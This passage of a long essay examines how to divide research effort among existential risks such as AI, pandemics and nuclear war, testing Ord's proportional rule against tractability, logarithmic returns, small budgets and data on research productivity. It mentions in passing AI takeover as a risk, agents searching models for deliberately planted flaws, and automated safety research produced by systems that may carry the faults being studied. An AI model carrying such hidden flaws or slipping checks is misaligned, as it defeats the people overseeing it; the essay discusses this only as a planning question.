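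Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability may matter less than size and neglectedness, because the amount of work still needed affects the expected benefit only through its logarithm. If fusion had a 50 percent chance of success after ten times the present total instead of a hundred times, the expected benefit would be 43 dollars per dollar. At ten thousand times the present total, it would be 11 dollars, so a thousandfold change in the estimated work makes only a fourfold difference to the benefit. Even a range from ten times to ten billion times the present total would make only a tenfold difference. This is fortunate, since estimating the work still needed involves more guesswork than estimating the other factors.

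But the logarithm doesn't limit the effect of p. If the chance of ever succeeding were 5 percent instead of 50, the benefit of fusion research would fall to about 2 dollars per dollar. Cotton-Barratt describes two kinds of problem whose tractability could be close to zero. A problem may be impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, so p is tiny. Or it may be solvable in principle but certainly not soon, like sending people to other stars. The next doubling of effort then achieves almost nothing, because the whole range of plausible difficulties lies far above present spending. His formula includes a separate factor for this second case.

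His conclusion therefore applies to problems that are plausibly soluble and might be easy, even if they might also be extremely hard. Even a tenfold difference in tractability can substantially change how research effort should be divided. In the three-risk example, it is enough to give the smallest risk as many researchers as the largest.

### The hundredfold range

Thomas Kwa defends a similar limit in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post from 2022. He thinks people suggest hundredfold differences in tractability too casually, because such a difference is a very strong claim. In his example, one person says that cause A is 300 times as large as cause B. Another agrees, but replies that B might be 100 times as tractable and should therefore get a third as much effort as A.

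Kwa assumes logarithmic returns and a baseline problem that one doubling of resources has a 10 percent chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10 percent. Kwa thinks most problems that are soluble in theory are at least that tractable. He expects that with a thousand times the present resources, humanity would have a much better than 10 percent chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but large, neglected problems of that kind are rare. Most problems that people seriously consider should therefore be between a tenth and ten times as tractable as the baseline.

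Kwa allows several exceptions. Clearing rubbish from a garden has linear returns, since twice the money removes twice the rubbish. Tractability per doubling then depends on how much someone has already spent. Some problems may be impossible to solve under the laws of physics, and others have no known approach. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because nobody had a way to begin.

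One person who replied to Kwa agreed with the argument but pointed out that people who understand a problem's structure don't need to assume logarithmic returns. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it, but doubling spending from 1 million to 2 million dollars wouldn't have produced one and delivered it to billions of people. Doubling it from 100 billion to 200 billion would have given a real chance of doing so. The problem's tractability was close to zero at one level of spending and high at another, and people knew this in advance.

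Another commenter doubted that the argument applies to fields that receive almost no money, because there may be a good reason for the neglect. This person had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisations to fund. A third pointed out that tractability depends on how people define a problem. Fewer than a tenth of the world's people are undernourished, but nobody describes global hunger as more than 90 percent solved. If people tend to define problems so that most of the work remains, the problems will look more alike in tractability than they are.

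Several commenters discussed a school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematical problem without solving it. One argued that the student should usually give the next 100 hours at least a 1 percent chance of success, since some trick might work. Another thought the chance could easily be lower if the student had already tried every available method and couldn't learn new ones. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality, and points out that a failure could mean either that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. Repeated failures with one method therefore lower the estimated tractability of the whole problem less than failures with many different methods would.

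Kwa's argument is convincing against anyone who uses tractability to cancel a 300-fold difference in size without giving a reason. It gives much weaker support to the proportional rule. In the three-risk example, the largest risk is only about three times the size of the next largest, so their order reverses if the smaller one is four times as tractable. A fourfold difference in tractability is well within Kwa's range.

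### Is AI risk less tractable than pandemic risk?

The four critics who noticed that Ord states his rule without proof also object that he barely estimates tractability. He devotes most of three chapters to the probabilities of the risks, but for tractability he relies on the assumption of ignorance. The critics suggest that he may have found probabilities easier to estimate, or may have expected any estimates of tractability to be too similar or too vague to use, but they would have liked him to give his reasons in the book.

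The critics also argue that we shouldn't assume ignorance about tractability for at least one pair of risks, AI and pandemics. Nobody has a precise account of how advanced AI would cause a catastrophe, so researchers disagree about when the danger will arrive and how quickly it will develop. The science of pandemics is much better understood, and the remaining problems are mostly in engineering, regulation and politics. The critics infer that AI risk probably has lower expected tractability than pandemic risk.

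This is a fair reason to doubt the ignorance condition, but it doesn't show how large the adjustment should be. If AI is the 10-point risk and engineered pandemics are the 3-point risk, AI would still get 78 of the 140 researchers if it were half as tractable. Pandemics would deserve more researchers than AI only if they were more than 3.3 times as tractable as AI.

Understanding a problem well doesn't guarantee that more effort will solve it. In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics, but they left the difficult rules on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines for later negotiation. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was ending 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly 500 million dollars. Scientists know how to make such vaccines, and the obstacle was political. Extra researchers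 can do little about political obstacles, whereas enough technical research, perhaps a very large amount, might make AI systems safe. That is a reason to rank AI risk above pandemic risk rather than below it.

The strongest evidence for the critics' ranking comes from people who work on AI. One reply to Kwa reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, saw no promising way to attack the core of the problem. If that is right, AI safety belongs among Kwa's exceptions, along with teleportation. Another reply cited Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker, as saying that nearly all the AI governance projects he examined were as likely to do harm as good. Extra money for such projects would have almost no expected benefit unless someone could tell the good ones from the bad. However, both remarks date from 2022 or earlier, and many technical safety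 researchers don't share the institute's pessimism.

Forethought's formula adds a more general reason for caution. Suppose a planner puts the risk from AI at 10 percent because there is a 90 percent chance that it is about 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is about 91 percent. The essay takes both possibilities seriously. AI takeover might be easy to avert or unlikely in the first place, like the feared computer failures of the year 2000, or anyone who builds a superintelligent system might doom humanity. Effort achieves little in either case, so the expected reduction in risk is only about a fifth of what it would be if the risk were firmly 10 percent. If the estimates for the other two risks are firm, the best division becomes roughly 43, 73 and 25 researchers. These probabilities are deliberately extreme, and the result assumes that α is the same for every risk. The essay warns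 that α varies enormously between problems, so the calculation can't establish that AI is less tractable. But two people who agree on 10 percent can still have good reasons to disagree about AI's share.

AI systems now do some of the research on AI safety. In 2025, Anthropic, an AI company, was testing agents that search other models for deliberately planted flaws. How this should change the division depends on how the AI systems help. If they make every safety researcher five times as productive, the factor of five goes inside the logarithm and the shares stay the same. Suppose instead that they work independently and do the work of 100 extra researchers on the largest risk, at no cost to the planner. The best division of the combined 240 is then about 171, 51 and 17, so 71 of the 140 human researchers should work on the largest risk, instead of 100.

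Neither case makes AI safety more tractable in the relevant sense, which would require each doubling of effort to remove a larger fraction of the risk. That could happen if automated researchers made progress on questions that people have been unable to answer. But people would still have to check the work, especially when the systems that produce it may have the faults being studied. If the same few experts do all the checking, a large increase in automated research might lower the risk only slightly.

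### Common errors in estimating tractability

Anyone who drops the ignorance condition has to estimate k for each risk, and a common error is to overlook a ceiling on what a method can achieve. Technical research on AI safety, for example, can't prevent every catastrophe involving AI, since someone might ignore its results. Suppose research could address only 2 points of a 10-point risk, however much money it received. If doubling the effort removes a tenth of that part, total risk falls by 0.2 points. A planner who applied the same tenth to the whole risk would expect it to fall by 1 point, five times the actual reduction.

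Defining a problem very broadly can mislead in a similar way, particularly in combination with Kwa's range. Suppose a planner is considering a project to detect new viruses in sewage, and then redefines the problem as preventing all biological catastrophes, which would be a thousand times as valuable to solve. Effort on the additional problems is negligible, so neglectedness hardly changes. If the planner assumes that tractability can't have fallen by more than a factor of a hundred, the project now looks at least ten times as good, although the money would pay for the same tests. Planners can avoid this error by comparing problems of similar breadth and defining each one by what the extra money would pay for.

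The planner also has to use the same boundaries when estimating size and counting effort. If the size of the risk includes every danger from AI, the planner should count more than the people whose job title mentions AI safety, because engineers who make AI systems more reliable and officials who write regulations may be reducing the same risk. Suppose the target is 100 people and the planner sees only 40 specialists. The field seems to need 60 more people, but it needs none if 60 people with other job titles already do equally useful work. The planner can also easily miss past work and future funding, especially for a danger that will attract more money as it approaches.

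Comparing spending in only one country or one year can also mislead. Suppose the world spends the same amount on two risks, but the United States pays for 80 percent of the work on the first and 20 percent of the work on the second. A planner who looked only at American budgets would conclude that the first risk receives four times as much as the second.

Errors multiply when an estimate has several factors. If size, tractability and neglectedness are each twice too high, the estimated marginal return is eight times too high. The errors may be correlated, since someone enthusiastic about a field may overrate all three. Adding more factors often makes this worse, because each one is another guess.

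A planner can guard against these mistakes by describing whom the field would hire if effort doubled, which projects the new people would start, and what those projects could plausibly achieve. If a field has recently doubled in size, comparing its results before and after gives a rough check on k.

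## Why the rule can mislead when there are only a few research areas

Ord's rule divides the effort of the whole world, where thousands of people work on many problems within each risk. Most actual decisions are smaller. A foundation may have to choose among three research areas, each of which it would staff and fund as a unit, or a university may have three posts to fill. Several assumptions that cause little error for the world as a whole become doubtful at this scale.

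### Areas that depend on one problem

An area that depends on solving a single problem may produce nothing for years and then all its results at once. That alone doesn't undermine the rule, because expected returns are still smooth for a planner who doesn't know when the solution will come. A planner who wants to minimise total risk also has no reason to accept a lower expected return in exchange for steadier progress, as an investor might.

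When there are only a few areas, what the planner already knows about one problem can make proportional shares a poor division. Suppose two areas address equally large risks. Solving the problem in the first may take anything from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The problem in the second is just as uncertain, but a team must first spend 60 researcher-years collecting data. With a budget of 100 researcher-years, proportional shares are 50 each, and the 50 in the second area achieve nothing. The best division is 20 and 80, which leaves 20 researcher-years for each problem after data collection and gives each about a 33 percent chance of being solved. The even split gives the first problem a 42 percent chance and the second none.

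The best shares also depend heavily on the budget. Below about 78 researcher-years, the planner should ignore the second area, but just above that, the second area should receive nearly nine tenths of the effort. With 1,000 researcher-years, the best division is 470 for the first area and 530 for the second, so the fixed cost hardly affects the split.

The approximation is more robust if the planner knows of no such fixed cost. Cotton-Barratt compares the even spread over orders of magnitude with a more realistic, humped curve, and in his illustration the two differ by little more than a factor of two over the central range. If the marginal return in one of two equal areas is twice what the planner thinks, the best division is 67 to 33 instead of 50 to 50. Dividing the budget evenly anyway is equivalent to losing about 6 percent of it.

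Dividing the problem into smaller questions doesn't necessarily make progress smoother. Cotton-Barratt points out that one of the questions may contain essentially all the difficulty, so answering the others helps very little. A planner who counts finished questions could then believe that an area is nearly complete when nobody has made progress on the hard part.

Returns also follow a different pattern if an area needs two separate solutions, such as a technique for making AI systems safe and a way of getting every company to adopt it. If each might take 1 to 10,000 researcher-years and effort is split evenly between them, the chance of finding both is 6 percent with 20 researcher-years in total, 25 percent with 200, and 56 percent with 2,000. The second tenfold increase raises the chance by more than the first, so this area should get a small share of a small budget and a larger share of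 a large one.

### Three researchers and three risks

With three researchers and risks of 10, 3 and 1 percentage points, the proportional rule assigns 2.1, 0.6 and 0.2 researchers. To find the best whole numbers, suppose the second researcher in an area adds half as much benefit as the first, the third adds a third as much as the first, and so on. This pattern is the whole-number version of logarithmic returns. It holds exactly if every researcher tries one idea, the values of the ideas follow an exponential distribution, and only the best idea in each area counts.

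The first researcher on the largest risk is then worth 10 units, the second 5 and the third 3.3. The first researcher on the middle risk is worth 3. All three should therefore work on the largest risk. A fourth should work on the middle one, since another person on the largest would add only 2.5. The smallest risk has no claim to anyone until there are at least twelve researchers, and with fourteen the best division is exactly 10, 3 and 1. (The same arithmetic, under the name of the D'Hondt method, divides parliamentary seats among parties in several countries.)

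Rounding the proportional shares to 2, 1 and 0 researchers would do almost no harm, because it brings 18 units of benefit instead of 18.3. Insisting that every area have somebody does much more harm, because giving each area one researcher brings only 14 units.

The accuracy of proportional shares depends on the number of units the planner can move between areas, which may be much smaller than the number of people. If useful work in each area takes a team of ten with its own equipment, 30 researchers make only three teams, and all three should work on the largest risk. The planner needs 140 researchers, or 14 teams, before proportional shares are exactly right.

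One researcher could instead spend some years on each risk. By the same arithmetic, a researcher with fourteen years would spend the first three on the largest risk and the fourth on the middle one, and finish with totals of 10, 3 and 1 years. If the danger arrives in five years, though, the researcher will not have worked on the smallest risk.

Working on everything at once would be a mistake. *Sequencing of Projects*, a blog post about how one person should schedule work, considers projects of fixed size and counts both the effort of completing them and the loss from waiting for their benefits. If two projects take a year each, working half-time on both finishes them together after two years. Doing them in turn finishes the first after one year and the second after two, so one benefit arrives earlier and the other is no later. The argument depends on one person controlling all the work.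 Waiting for a co-author or a journal can be a good reason to have a second project. The argument also depends on each project having a definite length, and a researcher who doesn't know how long a problem will take still has to decide when to leave it.

Indivisibility matters much less to the world as a whole than to a funder with three posts. Such a funder should anyway fill the gaps in how the world divides its researchers, as Ord advises. If 90, 35 and 5 people already work on the three risks, the next three researchers should all join the group of 5.

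### Finding out which area is more tractable

Someone thinking about the whole world's spending may understandably have no idea which risk is more tractable. That ignorance is hard to maintain when there are only three areas, because a planner can read the main papers in each, ask the leading researchers what they would do with twice the staff, and pay for a few small trials.

Learning how tractable each area is can be very valuable. Suppose two areas address equally large risks, and each doubling of effort in an area removes either 10 percent or 1 percent of its risk. The two possibilities are equally likely, independently for each area. A planner who can't tell the areas apart should split the budget evenly. If a study reveals how tractable each one is, the even split is still best when they are alike, which happens half the time. Otherwise, the more tractable area should receive ten elevenths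 of the budget, or about 91 percent.

When the areas differ, total benefit under the even split is proportional to

log(X ÷ 2) + 0.1 log(X ÷ 2),

where X is the budget. Under the better division it is proportional to

log(0.91X) + 0.1 log(0.09X).

The improvement equals that from a 47 percent budget increase. Since it is available only half the time, knowing the tractabilities in advance is worth about as much as a 21 percent increase. The study is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about 18 percent of the budget.

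Perfect knowledge is worth about a 42 percent larger budget with ten areas of this kind, and nearly 47 percent with a very large number. But the planner has to study more areas to obtain it. Suppose each study costs 5 percent of the budget. With two areas, studying both leaves 90 percent of the money, which achieves as much as 109 percent would have without the studies. With ten areas, studying them all leaves half the money, which achieves only as much as 71 percent would have. Skipping the studies can therefore be sensible when there are many areas but careless when there are only a few.

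These figures overstate the value of research on tractability, because they assume that each study always gives the right answer. If each study is wrong one time in four, studying both areas is worth only as much as increasing the budget by about 4 percent. A planner who expects to learn little from a few months of interviews may be right to skip them and use proportional shares. The most informative evidence about an area usually comes from years of work in it, and even that can be hard to interpret.

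### What a failure reveals

Wu analyses this difficulty in a mathematical model of one person trying to solve one problem. The solver can put effort into existing approaches or spend resources to think of a new one. Flawed approaches never work, while valid ones produce a breakthrough at a random time, which comes sooner on average if the problem is easy. The solver doesn't know which approaches are valid or whether the problem is easy.

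Suppose an approach has an even chance of being valid and the problem has an even chance of being easy. In a year, a valid approach has a 50 percent chance of success if the problem is easy and 5 percent if it is hard. After one year without success, the probability that the approach is valid falls from 50 to 42 percent, and the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50 to 57 percent. Because the problem is now more likely to be hard, every other approach is less promising too, including those nobody has thought of yet.

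A new approach now has about a 12.3 percent chance of success in its first year, against 8.6 percent for another year on the old one, so switching is better by 3.7 percentage points if a new approach takes little effort to find. If five approaches have each failed for a year, the difference is only 1.8 points, because the solver has come to suspect that the problem is hard and that valid approaches need more time. At some point the difference no longer justifies the effort of finding a sixth approach, and the solver should go back to one of the first five.

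Wu proves that the best policy alternates between new approaches and old ones. Over time, the solver also puts more effort into the existing approaches before looking for another. If the solver knew from the start how difficult the problem was, returning to an abandoned approach would never make sense.

This matters for the proportional rule when the research areas are different ways of reducing the same risk. For example, a planner might divide money among three kinds of technical research on AI safety. Failure in one should also lower the planner's expectations for the other two, though by less, and the best shares change with every year of results. The effect is much weaker for separate risks, since a failed attempt to develop a vaccine is hardly evidence about how difficult it is to deflect an asteroid.

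A second result, from Wu, concerns an investor who pays an entrepreneur with a share of the value of success. Both want to succeed as soon as possible, but the entrepreneur tries too few new approaches and stays with each one too long. The investor can offer a larger share for early success to encourage the entrepreneur to try more approaches at the start. If both grow more pessimistic over time, the investor also has a reason to raise the share later, and the best contract may tolerate early failure or even reward it.

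The model is about businesses, but research funders may face a similar problem. If one team in a field of fifty neglects an approach, another will probably try it. A planner who pays for only one team in each of three areas can't count on this, so dividing effort correctly among the areas may matter less than getting each team to change direction in time.

### Where one area ends and another begins

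Proportional shares have the advantage that dividing a risk into parts doesn't change the total effort on it, but this is true only if returns are logarithmic. For other values of the returns exponent η, an area's share depends on its size raised to the power 1 ÷ η, so listing the largest risk in several parts changes the result. The table shows how many of 140 researchers work on the 10-point risk when a planner lists it as one area, two equal areas or ten equal areas. The other two risks are still 3 points and 1 point.

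| Returns exponent η | One area of 10 points | Two areas of 5 points | Ten areas of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 127 | 117 | 70 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 75 | 87 | 110 |

If η is 0.5, a planner using the longest list assigns little more than half as many people to the same danger as a planner using the shortest. If η is 2, the planner using the longest list assigns more people to it.

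The contradiction comes from assuming that all the areas on the list are equally tractable. When η isn't 1, this can't be true of both the whole risk and its parts. If each of the ten parts responds to effort as strongly, relative to its size, as the 3-point risk does, then the whole responds less strongly than the 3-point risk when η is below 1, and more strongly when η is above 1. To divide effort correctly, the planner has to know at which level the assumption holds. A reasonable guide is to treat two bodies of work as separate areas if progress in one doesn't use up the good opportunities in the other. Research on pandemics probably contains several such areas.

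Some dangers fit equally well in two areas. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the catastrophe could count as an AI catastrophe or as an engineered pandemic. Suppose AI is the 10-point risk, engineered pandemics are the 3-point risk, and this scenario accounts for 1 of the 10 points. Moving it to pandemics changes the proportional shares from 100 and 30 researchers to 90 and 40. This is harmless if ten people move with it and continue to work on the same scenario. But if a separate department hires for each area, ten virologists with no particular interest in AI may replace ten AI specialists.

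### Areas that serve several risks

The rule assigns effort to risks, but funders usually pay for research areas, and the two correspond only if each area addresses one risk. Better diplomacy between great powers, for instance, might make both nuclear war and a careless race to build advanced AI less likely, so judging it by the size of either risk alone would understate its value.

The derivation of the rule extends to research areas that each affect several risks, if returns are logarithmic and the reductions from different areas add up. An area's weight is the sum, over the risks it affects, of the size of each risk times the fraction of that risk removed by doubling the effort in the area. Each area should receive effort in proportion to its weight.

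Suppose each of the three risks has its own research area, in which doubling the effort removes 10 percent of that risk. In a fourth area, such as diplomacy, doubling the effort removes 5 percent of each risk. The weights are then 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1 for the specialised areas and 0.7 for the fourth, so the best division of 140 researchers is about 67, 20, 7 and 47. The fourth area should have a third of the researchers, but someone who listed only the specialised areas would give it none.

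A defender of the rule can count each of the 47 shared researchers towards the three risks in proportion to the benefit. This adds 33, 10 and 3 researchers, which brings the totals back to 100, 30 and 10. It works because the fourth area removes the same fraction of every risk. If the fourth area instead removed 10 percent of the two smaller risks and none of the largest, the best division would be about 78, 23 and 8 researchers on the three risks and 31 in the fourth area. None of the shared researchers would then count towards the largest risk, so it would have only 78 people instead of 100. Work that lowers the chance of war or helps survivors to rebuild may be like this, if survivors of a nuclear war could use it but nobody could after losing control of advanced AI.

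A planner with dozens of areas might hope that such overlaps are spread fairly evenly over the risks, but when there are only three or four areas, one overlap can determine where a third of the researchers should go. It is then safer to estimate each area's benefit directly and use the sizes of the risks only as inputs to those estimates.

### One wrong estimate

Misjudging one risk by a factor of two does little damage, but estimates for catastrophes that have never happened can be wrong by a factor of ten, and on a short list an error that large can misdirect most of the effort. If the 10-point risk should have scored 1 point, the right division of the 140 researchers is 28, 84 and 28, and the planner who assigned 100, 30 and 10 has put more than half of them on the wrong risk.

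A single mistake does less damage when the list of risks is longer. In the next table, all the risks are the same size, but the planner believes one is ten times as large as the others.

| Number of risks | Share of budget in the wrong place | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 percent | 46 percent |
| 20 | 29 percent | 23 percent |
| 100 | 8 percent | 6 percent |

The last column shows the share of the budget that a planner with correct estimates could lose and still achieve as much as one who makes the mistake. With three risks, that share is nearly half.

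Equal shares would avoid this loss because they don't use the estimates. But equal shares do badly when one risk is ten times as large as the others, so they are safer only for someone who thinks the estimates contain almost no information. Someone who thinks the estimates contain some information can compromise by moving each one towards the average before dividing the effort. An estimate that depends on one person's judgement should move further than one that depends on a long record of events, such as the frequency of asteroid impacts. This adjustment is consistent with the proportional rule, which needs the best available estimate of each risk's size, and a single striking number is seldom the best estimate.

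### Betting on the best project

People who find it too hard to estimate how valuable each area is may still have an opinion about which is best. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, reportedly suggested in conversation that someone choosing among several projects should divide effort in proportion to the probability that each project is the best one. This rule requires that returns be logarithmic and diminish at about the same rate for every project, and that most of the total benefit come from whichever project turns out to be best.

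Two projects show the idea. Exactly one of them is valuable, and it is the first with 80 percent probability. The expected benefit is then proportional to

0.8 log x + 0.2 log(1 − x),

where x is the share of effort on the first project. This is largest when x is 0.8. The algebra is that of the proportional rule, with probabilities in place of the sizes of the risks.

One critic compared the idea to guessing a series of random digits, of which 80 percent are ones and 20 percent are zeros. Guessing "one" every time is the best strategy and is right 80 percent of the time, while guessing "one" in 80 percent of cases and "zero" otherwise is right only 68 percent of the time. The comparison isn't a good one because research usually has diminishing returns. In the guessing game, the hundredth guess of "one" is as useful as the first, so returns are linear and every guess should go to the likelier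 digit.

The same critic's example of a new company is more persuasive. The company has to choose between two very different products, and even a basic version of either would take a long time to build. If the first product has a 60 percent chance of being the better one, the company should build it and then reconsider, because splitting its staff 60 to 40 would delay both. A product has little value until a basic version is finished, and finishing it helps the company judge whether it chose well. If the company could count on recognising a wrong choice early, it might still expect to spend about 60 percent of its time on the first product over the years, but by switching products rather than splitting its staff.

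Another reader argued that the suggestion is false even when both of its conditions hold. In the reader's example, project A has a 1 percent chance of success, and project B has a 0.1 percent chance but would be worth ten times as much. The benefit of success in each grows with the logarithm of effort. The two projects therefore have the same expected value at every level of effort, and the best division is equal shares. They are extremely unlikely to both succeed, so nearly all the benefit would come from a single project, as the second condition requires. But if either succeeds, it is A about ten times out of eleven, so the suggested rule would give A 91 percent of the effort. That loses as much expected value as cutting the budget by more than 40 percent.

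The counterexample is correct. The probability that a project is the best doesn't account for how much the project is worth when it is the best. With logarithmic returns, effort should be proportional to expected value. If nearly all the benefit comes from the best project, a project's expected value is roughly the probability that it is the best times its value in that case. Kokotajlo's rule therefore needs a third condition, that every project would be worth the same amount if it were the best.

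The second condition also matters. If a planner is certain that two equally tractable risks are 10 and 9 points, then work on the first is certain to be the better project. The suggested rule would put all the effort into the first, although the best division is about 53 to 47.

The third condition may hold for existential risks. Suppose that at most one catastrophe would occur without further work, and that all existential catastrophes would be equally bad. The best project is then the one that addresses the catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and its value is the same whichever catastrophe that is. If the risks are also equally tractable, the probability that a project is the best equals its risk's share of the total risk, and Kokotajlo's rule becomes Ord's. This reason to trust Kokotajlo's rule doesn't apply to a choice among research areas within one risk, where one success might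 be worth far more than another.

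## What the record of research fields shows about diminishing returns

Historical data can be used to test whether a field's returns are logarithmic. If they are, and the field's resources grow by the same percentage every year, its total progress should rise in a straight line. If resources grow by 4 percent a year, for example, yearly progress should stay constant if the returns exponent η is 1 (the logarithmic case), grow by about 2 percent a year if η is 0.5, and shrink by about 4 percent a year if η is 2.

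### Discoveries, drugs and production costs

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) collects several records that seem to fit the straight line. The oldest comes from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries rises steadily over time while the resources of science grow exponentially. Rescher inferred a logarithmic relationship from this pattern. Cotton-Barratt derived it from theory before learning of Rescher's work, so he can't have fitted his theory to Rescher's data.

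However, someone has to decide which discoveries are first-rate. If scientists tend to name about the same number of great discoveries for every decade, the count will rise in a straight line whatever the true returns are.

New drugs are easier to count, and in the United States the number of newly approved drugs has grown roughly linearly while spending on developing them has grown exponentially. But a count of approvals gives the same weight to a cure and a slightly better painkiller. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not fully explain why approvals have grown more slowly than spending.

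Another weakness of both records is that time and resources increased together. If each discovery has to wait for the previous one, progress could be steady even if the extra money achieved nothing. Fields in which spending suddenly jumped or collapsed would be a better test.

The cost of making a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time its total output doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. The percentage differs between products. Cotton-Barratt attributes the pattern to logarithmic returns on the effort spent learning to produce more cheaply. This explanation assumes that the effort is proportional to output and that improvements multiply, so two improvements that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. But manufacturing repeats a known task, so experience curves are weak evidence about research on one-off problems.

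If risks behaved like production costs, each doubling of effort would remove a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. If that fraction were one tenth, η would be about 1.15. For three risks that would be 10, 3 and 1 points at the same low level of effort, the best division of 140 researchers would then be about 94, 33 and 13, which is close to proportional to the risks.

The evidence least favourable to the logarithm comes from Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. According to Cotton-Barratt, he found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in young ones. If progress grows with the square root of effort, η is 0.5. The difference between young and mature fields fits Cotton-Barratt's expectation that returns are higher at the start of a field. But Cotton-Barratt doubts that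 the number of first-rate contributors measures progress well, since one person may make several great discoveries and another only one.

The two curves are also hard to distinguish over a short range. Suppose a field grows from 100 to 1,000 contributors and the number of first-rate ones rises from 10 to 32, as the square root predicts. A logarithmic curve through the same two points differs most near the middle. At 316 contributors, it predicts about 21 first-rate ones, while the square root predicts about 18. Which curve fits better could therefore depend on whether three people are judged first-rate.

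### Output per researcher

The best-known measurements of diminishing returns come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They define research productivity as a field's rate of improvement divided by its number of researchers, and find that it is falling almost everywhere. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

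The table shows results from the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues. Where the table lists two figures, they come from two versions of the calculation. For the diseases, the first measures research effort by publications and the second by clinical trials.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
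| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7 or 11 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 9 or 16 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 21, or no fall |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 11 or 21 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | −0.6% or −5.7% | 116 or 12 |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −6.1% or −10.1% | 11 or 7 |
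| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% or −7.2% | 19 or 10 |

Logarithmic returns imply that output per researcher halves whenever effort doubles, so falling productivity is consistent with them. The important comparison is between how fast productivity falls and how fast effort grows. If effort grows at a steady rate, η is roughly the logarithm of the factor by which productivity fell, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which effort rose.

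For the US economy, research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s and research productivity fell by a factor of 41, so η is about 1.2. For computer chips it is about 1, because density kept growing by about 35 percent a year while the number of researchers rose. The same method gives about 1.3 to 1.4 for publicly traded firms that Bloom and colleagues could follow over four decades, whether success is measured by sales, employment, market value or sales per worker. These figures are the least reliable, because a firm's growth depends on much besides its research.

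These values are close to the logarithmic case, but they depend on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If progress in chips is measured in transistors per chip instead, the returns to research rose steeply, because each doubling of research effort multiplied density by more than thirty. A planner concerned with existential risk wants to know how many percentage points of risk the research removes, and a steady percentage improvement in vaccines or AI oversight doesn't necessarily remove a steady number of points.

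Estimates of diminishing returns also depend on how effort is measured. Research productivity for all cancers takes 116 years to halve if effort is measured in publications, but only 12 if it is measured in clinical trials. For cotton, productivity falls under one measure of effort and rises under the other. Bloom and colleagues also found two categories of cancer research in which productivity rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. At least some fields seem to become easier before they become harder, perhaps because early work provides tools for later researchers.

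### Patents and profits

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) deny that ideas are becoming harder to find. They object that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from economic growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and other factors. They instead counted patents, linking US patents to census records of firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose, as did highly cited patents and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

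They also estimated how patents respond when a firm spends more on research. Spending 10 percent more was associated with about 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. Taken literally, this means that η fell from 0.74 to 0.52, which is almost the square-root case. But the estimates aren't causal, and they concern one firm at a time. A firm that doubles its research hardly reduces the stock of easy problems that all firms share, but if the whole world doubled its research, that stock might shrink considerably. The η for the whole world, which is the one that matters for Ord's rule, could therefore be well above the η for a firm.

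Patents are an imperfect measure too, since Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting scarcer. The kind of research also changed during the period. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent, while the share from firms in information and professional services rose. Patents per dollar may have held up partly because researchers moved to younger fields, even if returns diminished within the old ones.

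Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, blames markets. If farmers don't buy better seeds, crop yields will stagnate however good the research is. It also notes that the stock-market value of the average patent has fallen, although breakthroughs per dollar have increased. Research on existential risks can fail in the same way, since a technique for making AI safer is of little use if companies don't adopt it. A planner who sees risk falling slowly might wrongly conclude that researchers have run out of good ideas.

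*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) measures what US manufacturers earn from research instead of what they patent, and finds that the marginal return has doubled since the 1970s. The paper's explanation is that new products now make rivals' products obsolete more quickly, so firms need a higher return to justify research whose value won't last. One firm's gain is then partly its rivals' loss, so the finding is much weaker evidence of rising returns for the field as a whole than for the firm.

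In a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City paper, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk offer another explanation, which is that researchers lack equipment and other research capital. They estimate that the patent output of research labour has grown by about 1 percent a year. If they are right, counting researchers alone can make a field look exhausted when it is only short of laboratories or computers.

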